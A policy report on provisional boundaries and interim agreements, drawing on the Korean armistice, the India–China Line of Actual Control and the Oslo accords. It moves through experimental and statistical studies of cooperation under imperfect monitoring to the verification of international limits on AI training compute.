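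Even so, the two countries needed another eleven years to agree on how the joint authority would work, and production began only in 2005. The equal split helped, because neither country could gain an advantage over the other by delaying the boundary talks. The two were also on good terms, and oil companies would have hesitated to invest in a disputed seabed without a deal.

China and Japan reached a similar understanding in June 2008 about the East China Sea. Japan wants a boundary halfway between the coasts, while China claims the shelf as far as a trench near Okinawa. They agreed to jointly develop one block straddling the halfway line, and China agreed that Japanese companies could invest in the Chunxiao gas field, on China's side of the line. Both reserved their legal positions. The plan for the joint block needed a treaty to take effect, and the two governments held one round of talks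 on it in July 2010. That September, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim. China postponed the next round, and the two governments never concluded the treaty.

The collision stopped the talks, but China also had less reason to resume them. It could produce gas alone on its side of the halfway line, where Japan had not drilled, and it kept building platforms there. Japan protested that the wells might draw gas from the Japanese side, and China replied that it was working in undisputed Chinese waters. The understanding was also unpopular with Chinese nationalists, so a treaty would have hurt the government politically at home while bringing it little extra gas.

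### The Korean armistice

The line that has divided Korea since 1953 follows the front at the end of the war. According to Unified Command (1953), the American-led authority for the UN forces, the Chinese and North Korean negotiators first wanted the 38th parallel, which had divided Korea before the war. The UN side insisted on the line of contact because it was easier to defend.

The two sides in the Korean War marked a first line on 27 November 1951 and agreed that it would be final if they signed an armistice within thirty days. Otherwise they would redraw it to match the front. They missed the deadline by a year and a half. In June 1953 they tentatively agreed on a new line, but China and North Korea attacked on the night of 13 July and had the line redrawn to include their gains. A provisional line that moves with the front gives each side a reason to attack before the line becomes final.

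Under *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953), each army withdrew two kilometres from the demarcation line, which left a demilitarised zone between them. The commanders recommended that governments hold a political conference within three months to discuss a peaceful settlement and the withdrawal of foreign forces. The armistice would stay in force until the two sides expressly replaced it.

The Geneva conference opened late, in April 1954, and lasted fifty days, according to The Asan Forum's *The 1954 Geneva Conference on Korea*. The countries that had fought under the UN flag insisted on UN authority and supervised elections, and the communist delegations rejected these terms. The Chinese Foreign Ministry still blames the United States for the failure. In November 1954, the State Department records, the UN side reported that Geneva had been the promised conference and that its failure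 did not affect the armistice. Because the armistice had no expiry date, the armistice line stayed in place after the talks meant to replace it failed.

The armistice also limited weapons, and inspectors monitored this part. Neither side could bring in more troops or arms than it removed. Teams from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia watched five ports of entry on each side, but had no right to examine secret designs. The limit on weapons lasted less than four years.

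Time's *The End of 13D*, named after the armistice's paragraph on weapons, gave the UN side's account. North Korea built railways around the inspected ports and brought in new equipment by train. It had no jets at the end of the war but more than 500 by the spring of 1957, along with 25 airfields. The UN side suspended inspections in the South in 1956, and in June 1957 it announced that the limit on weapons no longer bound it. American nuclear weapons arrived in the South early the next year.

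The airfields broke no rule, because the UN side had dropped its demand to limit them in order to get the armistice signed. In November 1956 Parsons, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs*, advised against suspending the limit on weapons because there was no sharp communist build-up at the time. Parsons added that the UN side had itself not kept proper records of its worn-out equipment, and that its commander did not want to report the new types he planned to bring in. In *The Journal of Soviet Ambassador to the DPRK A. M. Puzanov*, Puzanov (1957) reports that North Korea's foreign minister told him the Americans were inventing violations to justify their own deliveries.

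The inspected limit on weapons failed because both armies wanted newer ones and trains could avoid the inspected ports. But the armistice line held, since neither army could push it forward without starting a battle. Unified Command had never relied much on inspectors and expected the threat of a prompt response to protect South Korea. On the day of the armistice, sixteen governments declared that they would resist a new attack together.

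The Korean armistice set no boundary at sea. It gave the UN side five island groups near the North Korean coast, and the UN side later drew a sea boundary that North Korea doesn't accept. The North and South Korean navies fought there in 1999, 2002 and 2009, and in 2010 North Korean artillery killed four people on one of the islands.

The demarcation line on land has also become harder to find. Only about 200 of its original 1,292 markers are still in good condition, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *После ранения трёх солдат Сеул предложил КНДР сверить границу* (2026). North Korean troops have been adding mines and fences along the line since 2024. The Straits Times' *South Korea fired warning shots after North Korean soldiers crossed demarcation line* (2026) reports 17 crossings in 2025. The South Korean military had counted 50 in 2026 by late October, according to Boston 25 News' *South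 Korea proposes military talks with North Korea*. The military responded with broadcasts and warning shots. North Korea denied that its soldiers had crossed.

On 21 September 2026, mines injured three South Korean soldiers. Seoul concluded that North Korea had planted the mines south of the Military Demarcation Line (MDL), and North Korea again denied responsibility. A month later, Seoul proposed talks to confirm where the line runs. South Korea's deputy defence minister warned that troops were acting on different ideas of where it was, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul proposes talks with Pyongyang over disputed MDL, but response unlikely*.

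### The Line of Actual Control

India and China have promised since 1993 to respect the line between them, but they have never agreed where it runs. They fought a border war in 1962. According to TRT Haber's *Çin ve Hindistan, sınır sorunların çözümü için yürütülen görüşmelerin yeni turunu yaptı*, China still claims 90,000 square kilometres in the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh, and India claims 38,000 in Aksai Chin, which China holds.

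In the *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace and Tranquility* (1993), India and China promised to observe the "line of actual control" until they settled the boundary. Soldiers who crossed the line would go back as soon as the other side cautioned them. References to the line would not prejudice either country's position on the boundary. The two governments left verification for later, and promised to check the line together "when necessary" in places where they disagreed about its location.

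A second agreement, in 1996, banned soldiers from opening fire within two kilometres of the line and committed the two governments to exchanging maps. They exchanged maps of the middle sector, the least disputed, but the effort failed in the west in 2002. Each side had reason to draw its line as far forward as it could, and a government that accepted a line further back might seem to be giving up land.

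Article IX of a 2013 agreement, which the Indian Defence Review reproduces, extended the protection to each side's view of where the line itself ran. This made the agreement easier to sign but left the basic duty vague, because a patrol could be inside its own territory on one side's map and several kilometres over the line on the other's.

On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with stones and clubs in the Galwan Valley. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths. These were the first deaths in a clash on the Line of Actual Control since 1975. Neither side fired, so the 1996 rule against shooting seems to have survived although the promise to pull back failed. The rule is much clearer than the line, which each side maps differently.

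The causes of the crisis are disputed. India accused China of trying to change the line by force, while China accused Indian troops of crossing it and building on the Chinese side. Both countries had been building roads near the line for years, which let them bring in troops faster. Neither could be sure the other would be content with its existing positions once it could reinforce them more easily.

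The standoff lasted more than four years. In October 2024 the governments agreed on how to patrol Depsang and Demchok, which Business Standard's *India, China hold 'constructive' talks on LAC border situation in Ladakh* describes as the last two friction points in the region. At some other points they had already created buffer zones where neither army patrols. These measures manage contact between the armies but do not settle who owns the land.

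A new face-off began at the other end of the border in July 2026, when Chinese troops reportedly pitched tents in Arunachal Pradesh. The Indian Express' *India-China LAC face-off* (2026) places the tents within 6 to 7 kilometres of the line as India sees it, while The Free Press Journal's *India-China Face-Off Continues In Arunachal Pradesh* (2026) places them 6 to 7 kilometres inside it. The Indian army had dismissed reports of Chinese camps in the state earlier in the year, but in October the head of India's border police confirmed that face-offs were continuing. Nobody had reported any casualties.

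China and India are still seeking a final settlement. They held their 25th round of boundary talks in August and plan another in 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, India hold special representatives talks on boundary question in Beijing* (2026). Financial Express' *What is happening along the India-China border in Arunachal* reports that, according to India, they have also agreed to discuss a better shared understanding of the line in some areas. That would be a modest step towards the joint checking they promised in 1993.

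### The Oslo accords

The Oslo accords set a time limit on their interim arrangements. On 13 September 1993, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) signed a Declaration of Principles under which Palestinians would govern themselves in parts of the West Bank and Gaza for at most five years. During that period, the two sides would negotiate over Jerusalem, refugees, Israeli settlements, security and borders. The interim terms were not to prejudice the outcome of these negotiations.

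A second agreement, in September 1995, divided the West Bank into three kinds of area. In Area A, the new Palestinian Authority handled civil affairs and security. In Area B, it handled civil affairs, while Israel kept overall responsibility for security. Israel kept control of Area C, which included the settlements and most of the land. Israel was to hand over more land in three later stages.

| Step | Planned for | What happened |
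|---|---|---|
| Israeli withdrawal from most of Gaza and from Jericho | April 1994 | Completed in May 1994 |
| Palestinian elections | July 1994 | Held in January 1996 |
| Start of talks on the final settlement | May 1996 | Opened on time, then stalled for years |
| Last of the three further withdrawals | September 1997 | Never took place |
| End of the interim period | May 1999 | Passed without a settlement |

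In July 2000 President Clinton brought the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, and the PLO leader, Yasser Arafat, to Camp David, but they did not reach an agreement. A Palestinian uprising began in September, and further talks ended in January 2001 without a deal. The interim arrangements remained in place decades after their five-year term ended.

One explanation for the failure is that Israel expanded its settlements while the talks were pending. The number of settlers in the West Bank, not counting East Jerusalem, rose from roughly 110,000 in 1993 to more than 190,000 in 2000. Palestinians argued that this violated the 1995 agreement, which barred either side from changing the territory's status before the final talks were over. Israel replied that the accords did not ban building in settlements and had left their future to those talks. If this explanation is right, the "without prejudice"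 clause protected the Palestinians' legal claim but did not stop their bargaining position from getting worse. One difficulty with it is that settlements can be removed, as Israel had shown in Sinai in 1982, and in 2000 Barak was willing to give up some in the West Bank.

Many Israelis blame violence for the failure of the Oslo accords. Hamas, which rejected the accords, and other groups carried out suicide bombings from 1994, and a series of attacks in February and March 1996 killed about sixty people. Israel had handed over land expecting greater security, and critics accused Arafat of tolerating the attacks, or at least doing too little to stop them. The bombings probably helped Benjamin Netanyahu, an opponent of the accords, win the election in May 1996. But the Palestinian Authority arrested many militants that year, and the talks made little progress in the following years even though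 far fewer Israelis were killed.

The timetable may have been a mistake. Its designers hoped that small steps would build trust before the hardest decisions, much as in Watson's model of starting small. But the delay also gave opponents years to act. In February 1994 an Israeli settler murdered 29 Palestinians at prayer in Hebron, and in November 1995 an Israeli opposed to the accords assassinated the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin. People whom neither leadership fully controlled could therefore make either side look treacherous. A quick final settlement would have given opponents less time, but it is doubtful that either leader could have signed one in 1993.

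A more pessimistic view is that no final settlement would have satisfied both sides, and that postponement hid this. Accounts of Camp David differ. Dennis Ross, the chief American negotiator, mostly blamed Arafat for refusing the terms on offer. Robert Malley, another member of the American team, argued with Hussein Agha in 2001 that all three parties shared the blame and that the offer was less generous than Israelis believed. The two sides came closer in the later talks, which is some evidence that a deal was possible, although they still disagreed about refugees and Jerusalem.

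These explanations are compatible, and the record is not enough to test them separately. The order of concessions probably made the other problems worse. The PLO recognised Israel's right to exist in 1993, before the interim period began. Israel recognised the PLO as the Palestinians' representative but did not accept a Palestinian state. Israel also held most of the land and could slow its withdrawals when it was dissatisfied. The Palestinians had fewer peaceful ways to respond to a missed deadline, and the accords provided for arbitration only if both sides agreed.

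### When waiting favours one side

Postponing a settlement was easiest to sustain where neither side could gain much advantage over the other in the meantime. Malaysia and Thailand share each year's income from the area they both claim equally, and Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty leaves claims where they stood in 1959. The East China Sea understanding and the Oslo accords did not prevent one side from continuing to drill or build during the talks.

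Korea does not fit this explanation easily. South Korea became far richer than the North, and North Korea later built nuclear weapons, yet the line on land hardly moved. Powell's argument about shifting power helps to explain why. He argues that a shift leads to war only if it is large compared with the losses from fighting, and a second Korean war would be ruinous for both sides.

A state can also exploit an advantage without fighting by advancing in steps too small to justify a war. Putting up a few tents, a gas platform or a row of houses may be such a step. This is harder in Korea, where soldiers respond to even a short crossing with warning shots. On the Indian border, two maps conflict over a strip of land, so a small advance there may not count as a breach.

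Seeing a breach is therefore only part of the problem. Everyone could see Israeli settlements growing, but the two sides disagreed about whether the accords allowed it and had no agreed response. (Crossings aren't always visible either. Between 1974 and 1990 South Korea found four tunnels that the North had dug under the demilitarised zone.)

Provisional arrangements also differ in what happens if talks fail. The Korean armistice and the Malaysian–Thai arrangement continue, so a missed date changes little. The Oslo accords left unclear what would follow the five-year interim period, and as May 1999 approached, Arafat threatened to declare a state and Israel threatened to respond by annexing land. An arrangement that continues by default avoids such a crisis but also removes much of the pressure to settle, which suits the side content with the status quo.

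Over time, one side may want to make a provisional line permanent. In October 2026 Kim Jong Un called for the border with South Korea to be "a permanent line never to be crossed". In November South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, still hoped for talks on a formal end to the Korean War, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea's Lee says hopes reopening talks with North Korea*.

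## What statistics and experiments show

The Korean armistice line has lasted since 1953, while the Oslo timetable collapsed within seven years, but a few cases aren't enough to tell which terms made the difference. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing many agreements. Economists have created small agreements in the laboratory, where they can change one condition at a time.

### Ceasefires and settled borders

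In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) used hazard analysis to study why peace lasts after some wars between states and not after others. This method estimates how the risk of renewed fighting at any given time depends on the features of a case. Peace lasted longer where the parties had created demilitarised zones, brought in peacekeepers, obtained explicit third-party guarantees or set up joint commissions to resolve disputes.

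Most of these measures don't require either army to open its arsenal to inspection. A demilitarised zone makes a surprise attack harder, and a joint commission lets a government complain before it retaliates. They can also work while the underlying dispute is unsettled.

But governments choose their ceasefire terms, and those that already want peace may accept stronger ones, so stronger terms may go with longer peace without causing it. To test this, Fortna controlled for other influences on the chance of renewed war, including how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war had been and how strong the two sides were. Stronger agreements still went with longer peace. However, she couldn't control for leaders' private willingness to fight again, and wars between states are rare, so any such sample is small.

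Final borders seem to help too. In *Signing Up for Peace*, Owsiak (2012) assembled a data set of boundary agreements covering 1816 to 2001 and found that once neighbours had settled their borders, they were less likely to go to war or to have militarised disputes, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force.

The finding doesn't show that a provisional line is more dangerous than no line, because unsettled borders include lines that both armies have respected for decades as well as borders in open dispute. Neighbours may also settle their borders because relations have already improved. Gibler and Owsiak (2018) found little evidence that democracy explains both the settlements and the peace between neighbours, since two neighbours were rarely both democracies before their first border agreement.

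### What governments write into treaties

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) examines a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register their treaties. The agreements cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most have an end date, including more than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. Interim arrangements are therefore not unusual, although many scholars had assumed that states make their promises credible by binding themselves permanently.

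About 70% of the agreements have a withdrawal clause, but only 19% have an escape clause, which lets a party temporarily suspend its obligations without leaving. Just over half provide for monitoring, which may consist only of governments reporting on themselves.

About 63% of disarmament agreements give an international organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Formal punishments are much rarer in security agreements than in economic or human rights agreements, almost half of which have them. This is consistent with the view that arms control is largely self-enforcing.

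These figures describe what treaties contain, not whether governments carry out the provisions or whether the provisions work. The sample includes only treaties, so it leaves out the kinds of promise that most often lack verification, such as matching statements like those of 1977 and the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

### Why unmonitored agreements can look so good

Nearly half of the sampled agreements have no monitoring provisions, but their parties did not necessarily take a great risk. Koremenos argues that states fit the terms to the problem. States setting a technical standard may disagree about which one to adopt, but once they have chosen, nobody gains by using a different one. Monitoring is more useful where each party would like to cheat while the others comply.

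This makes simple comparisons of monitored and unmonitored agreements misleading. Suppose states sign 50 agreements that are easy to keep and 50 that are hard. They leave the easy ones unmonitored and keep 90% of them. They monitor the hard ones and keep 70%, but would have kept only 40% without monitoring. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that monitoring lowers compliance by 20 percentage points, when it raised compliance with the hard agreements by 30 points.

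Selection can also make agreements look more effective than they are, because states tend to sign agreements they already expect to keep. In 2000, for example, Beth Simmons reported that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund duty not to restrict certain foreign payments were much more likely to leave those payments free. Jana von Stein reanalysed this in 2005 and attributed much of the difference to the kind of government that accepted the duty.

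Easy agreements have a good record without monitoring, but it would be risky to expect the same of a hard agreement on AI. An agreement on compute would be hard if a secret training run could bring a large advantage, and there are few unmonitored hard agreements from which to estimate its chances of success.

### Starting small in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning players to conditions. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) used this approach to test whether cooperation grows if the first step is small. In the experiment, 110 University of Wisconsin undergraduates played 1,100 two-person games in total, never with the same partner twice.

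Each game was a prisoner's dilemma played over two periods. In each period, a player could take some points or give the partner three times as many. The total stakes were fixed, and a computer varied the share that fell in the second period.

| Share of stakes in second period | Cooperation in first period | Cooperation in second period | Average joint earnings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
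| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Small first stakes made players far more willing to cooperate at the start. Joint earnings were highest when the second period was worth about one and a half to two times as much as the first. Even then, pairs captured only about a third of the possible gain. A pair would earn 20 points if both players always took and 60 if both always gave.

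Most early cooperation didn't last. In games with something at stake in both periods, both players cooperated in the first period 232 times. Both cooperated again in only 26 of those games, and both defected in 127. Andreoni and Samuelson had predicted such reversals when the stakes were higher in the second period, because even a player who plans to defect later has reason to look cooperative while less is at stake.

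A rival that keeps to a small limit may therefore be reliable, or may be waiting to defect when more is at stake. The players also knew that the second period was the last, so nobody could punish a defection in it. The experiment is therefore a better guide to a series of small steps towards one decisive prize than to an arms limit with no end date. A government that hopes to build trust through modest early limits on compute would do better not to leave most of the stakes to the last step.

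### When a breach might be a mistake

Under a grim trigger, a single accidental breach ends cooperation permanently. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied what people do instead by having 384 subjects at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a seven-in-eight chance of another round after each one.

In the main versions, a computer had a one-in-eight chance of reversing each player's choice. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. If two well-meaning players both used a grim trigger, they would have only about a 12% chance of getting through eight rounds without an accidental defection.

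When games included errors and cooperation could pay, players cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and some later tried cooperating again. The strategies that earned the most in these games did not retaliate after a first defection.

When cooperation was most valuable, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors and 82% with an error rate of one in sixteen, but only 59% with an error rate of one in eight. Some players cooperated at first and then began to defect, hoping that their partners would blame the computer. The open-science network FORRT records one successful replication of the study, published in 2016.

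Governments have sometimes shown similar patience. When the Soviet Union was late in dismantling old launchers, for example, Washington accepted a Soviet remedy. But participants in the experiment could always see a breach and were unsure only of the intention behind it. A government watching foreign data centres might not see the breach.

### What each side can see

That problem is closer to the one studied in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), which compared three kinds of monitoring in otherwise similar games. The details here come from the 2015 working paper, in which 206 subjects at New York University played games of repeated rounds, with a 90% chance of another round after each one.

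Under perfect monitoring, players saw what their partner did. Under public monitoring, they saw a signal of the partner's action that was wrong 10% of the time, and they saw the signal their partner received. Under private monitoring, each player saw only their own noisy signal about the other. Private monitoring most resembles national technical means, since a government knows what its own satellites show but not what its rival has concluded.

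In theory, private monitoring should make cooperation much harder. Suppose a player sees a bad signal about a partner who has cooperated. The partner doesn't know about the signal, so any retaliation will look like an unprovoked attack. The strategies theorists have found for sustaining cooperation here have players choose at random, with carefully calculated probabilities.

In the last four games of each session, the subjects still cooperated 46% of the time under private monitoring, compared with 46% under perfect monitoring and 58% under public monitoring. The rate under private monitoring was not statistically significantly different from either of the others. However, Aoyagi and colleagues found that players were less forgiving under private monitoring than under public monitoring. This gives some support to joint commissions like the one that handled complaints under SALT I, because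 they let two governments compare what they have seen before a misunderstanding becomes harder to resolve.

The higher figure under public monitoring doesn't show that noise helps, since earlier experiments disagree about whether a little noise raises or lowers cooperation.

The result is also only limited support for unverified agreements, because every version of the game had monitoring. Even the noisy signals arrived at once and were right 90% of the time. After each game, players also saw everything their partner had actually done, which rival governments almost never see. The temptation to cheat was modest, since players earned about 42 points a round on average from mutual cooperation, about 50 from cheating a cooperative partner, and about 20 from mutual defection. With these payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the simple compliance condition holds with a detection lag of up to twelve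 rounds. The experiment shows that people can cooperate on imperfect information when the terms are favourable, but it did not test a long lag or a large gain from cheating.

### Promises that cost nothing

The players in these games could not talk to each other. A 2006 experiment by the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested the effect of a bare promise. One player could trust a partner with a decision. The partner could keep most of the money or roll a die that would probably leave the first player with a good share. A first player who received nothing could not tell whether the partner had cheated or rolled badly.

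Some partners could first send a written message, and many used it to promise to roll. The promise wasn't binding and the players stayed anonymous, yet 67% of the partners who could send a message chose to roll, compared with 44% of those who could not. The first players also trusted their partners more often when messages were allowed. Charness and Dufwenberg thought people felt guilty about letting down someone who was relying on them.

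So an unverifiable promise can change behaviour, at least between individuals. But a third of the partners who could send a message still didn't roll. And a head of government who breaks a promise to a rival may feel little guilt if advisers describe breaking it as a duty to the country.

### Surveys and role-playing games about AI

Research on AI agreements is mostly about what the public wants. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries. Respondents chose between policies whose features varied at random, which made it possible to estimate how much each feature mattered to them. They strongly supported regulating AI, and generally favored safety over innovation, international rules over national ones, and government oversight over self-regulation by companies.

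Americans seem to share this preference even when they think of AI as a contest. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important and viewed possible Chinese dominance very unfavourably, but still preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern AI.

In a survey by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Americans read arguments for and against a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons and have an international agency enforce the ban. Afterwards, 74% wanted their government to work for the treaty, down from 81% in 2024. Support was almost the same among Republicans and Democrats. Because the proposal combined the ban with the agency, the result doesn't show how many would accept the ban alone.

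That difference could be large. In parallel surveys in the United States and China, respondents in each country trusted the other country's government less than any other institution they were asked about. People may favor an international body partly because they would not have to rely on a rival's word.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants act as governments and companies developing advanced AI. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. These findings are observations by the people who ran the games, who didn't vary one condition at a time.

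None of these surveys or games compared AI agreements that differed only in whether states could verify them, so they give no direct estimate of how much support or compliance an agreement would lose without verification. A survey could measure the loss of support fairly cheaply by describing the same compute limit to everyone and varying only the provisions for checking it. Compliance would be harder to study, but organisers of role-playing games could give some teams inspectors and others only uncertain intelligence reports.

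### From the laboratory to rival governments

The formal models predict the direction of several results. In the Harvard experiment, players cooperated 49% to 61% of the time in the noisy versions that had a cooperative equilibrium (a pattern of cooperation that neither player would gain by abandoning) and 32% of the time in the version that had none. The payoffs in that last version would satisfy the simple compliance condition if breaches were detected at once and nobody made mistakes, but errors in one choice out of eight removed every cooperative equilibrium. The condition ignores such errors, and any real agreement has some false alarms and accidents, so the tolerable lag in detecting breaches is likely to be shorter than the formula suggests.

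The models are worse at predicting how the size of the stakes affects cooperation. Under the compliance condition, multiplying every payoff by ten changes nothing, but the Wisconsin students cooperated less when more was at stake. In the last period, with no future cooperation left to protect, 38% cooperated when a tenth of the stakes remained, compared with only about 10% when all of them remained. Compliance with a limit that demands little may therefore be weak evidence of compliance with one that demands a lot, which is another reason not to read too much into promises that require a government to give up almost nothing.

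Cooperation among the Wisconsin students fell as they played more games, averaging 34% overall but 26% in the last ten rounds. Students can learn from twenty partners in an hour, whereas governments may get only one attempt at an agreement on advanced AI. The students also knew the payoffs exactly and risked only a few dollars. No player could use a successful betrayal to dominate the next game, so these experiments leave out the lasting advantage a cheater might gain.

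Psychologists have repeatedly found that groups compete more than individuals in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Because governments are groups, this suggests that experiments with single students overstate how readily states would cooperate. But officials can consult experts and spend months on a decision, while the average choice in the Harvard experiment took 1.3 seconds.

Ceasefires involve real governments and far greater stakes, but their parties have just fought each other, so they know how destructive another war would be and something about each other's strength. The United States and China have no comparable experience with advanced AI, and a government that expects to win the race may see less reason for restraint than one that has recently fought to a stalemate.

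## Where limits on AI compute hold and where they fail

A government can learn a good deal about a rival's computing power without the rival's help, because few factories make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. It can learn much less about how the chips are used. Until inspections are ready, an agreement on compute would have to depend mostly on things outsiders can count, such as chips and data centres.

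### What outsiders can count

Researchers already estimate the world's stock of AI chips from public sources. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how the research institute Epoch AI estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' notes and the press. Customs records also show roughly where the computing power ends up. Since 2022, 72% of it has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The institute has also estimated the size of individual sites, and puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

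The owners of AI chips are easier to identify than the buildings that house them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but only 15% to specific facilities. The search for buildings covered only large sites, and intelligence agencies can presumably find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Many of these may belong to small firms. But if one state secretly held them all and could run them together, it might perform 10^27 operations, a hundred times the EU's threshold, in about a month.

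Satellites can pick out large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this works reliably for sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a standard unit. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test in which a classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, so the real threshold could be quite different.

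Electricity records are less useful. A utility would notice the steady load of a 10-megawatt site, but smelters, cryptocurrency mines and hundreds of other data centres also draw steady loads, and a foreign government can't count on the utility's cooperation. If a state actively conceals its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

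Given these figures, outsiders could police only some compute limits. The chip in the earlier example does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about the same as an H100. Ten thousand of them can do about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. A ban on training runs above 10^25 operations would therefore need inspectors or chip tracking from the first day, because a cluster too small for satellites to identify could break it. Breaking a limit of 10^27 operations within a year would take about 80,000 chips, which are much harder to hide.

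### What a known cluster is doing

A state can find a rival's data centre without learning what it is used for. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that a state watching on its own can learn the broad outline of a rival's activity, such as its investment in chips and power. Even good spies are unlikely to have reliable access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres, so learning those details requires the rival's cooperation.

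Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to work out what that cooperation could involve. They considered rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and assumed that some states would be determined to hide violations. They describe six layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips do
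- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each verification layer could check compliance on its own if fully developed, so the parties would not have to depend on any single one. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

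Harack and colleagues similarly concluded that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic: developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, algorithms may improve fast, and an agreement might have to cover even secret military work. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute, but devices outside the chips might take only months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years.

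These are forecasts, and nobody has tested a finished system against a hostile government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, still rates verifiable training records as needing research and development.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined which part of a verification system would fail first. They sorted the measures in eight proposals by purpose: watching known facilities, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. The proposals concentrate on known facilities. If inspectors can't tell what a cluster there is doing, they can simply cut its power and check that it stays off. New chips are also fairly easy to track, since one company, TSMC, dominates advanced packaging and only three companies make the specialised memory. Finding hidden chips is the weak point, and it gets harder as the compute needed for a violation falls.

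If the parties tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for chips sold before the agreement. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that this stock tripled in 2025, so each year without tracking leaves many more chips to look for later. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what they would do about a violation. Even a technically sound system might not deter cheating if the parties had not agreed on a response.

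### A round number that wears out

A compute threshold is a provisional boundary, and a round number gives negotiators a focal point. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a stated size, and all four set the limit at a power of ten (10^24, 10^25 and, in two cases, 10^27). Negotiators probably wouldn't spend long choosing between 3 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25. They might still disagree about which power of ten to use, since the highest of the four limits is a thousand times the lowest.

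The Korean armistice line stays where the commanders put it, but what a developer can do below a compute threshold changes every year. Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the largest permitted training run becomes more valuable:

effective compute after T years = cap × g^T

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a compute cap held for two years permits nine times the effective compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates close to that rate, but others are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is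 between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how little compute later developers need to match an ability that someone has already reached.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of estimate | Effective compute under a fixed cap after two years | Where a 10^25 cap would have to be by then to keep its effect |
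|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 100 times | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10^21 |

All these estimates are uncertain. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, and models soon score too high on any one benchmark for it to show a long trend. The estimates also come from years without a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, replacing an older design with the transformer, the basis of modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If an agreement stopped developers from training ever larger models,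 they might gain less from new methods, and they would have no stronger models from which to train small ones. The threshold might then lose its effect more slowly than the table suggests.

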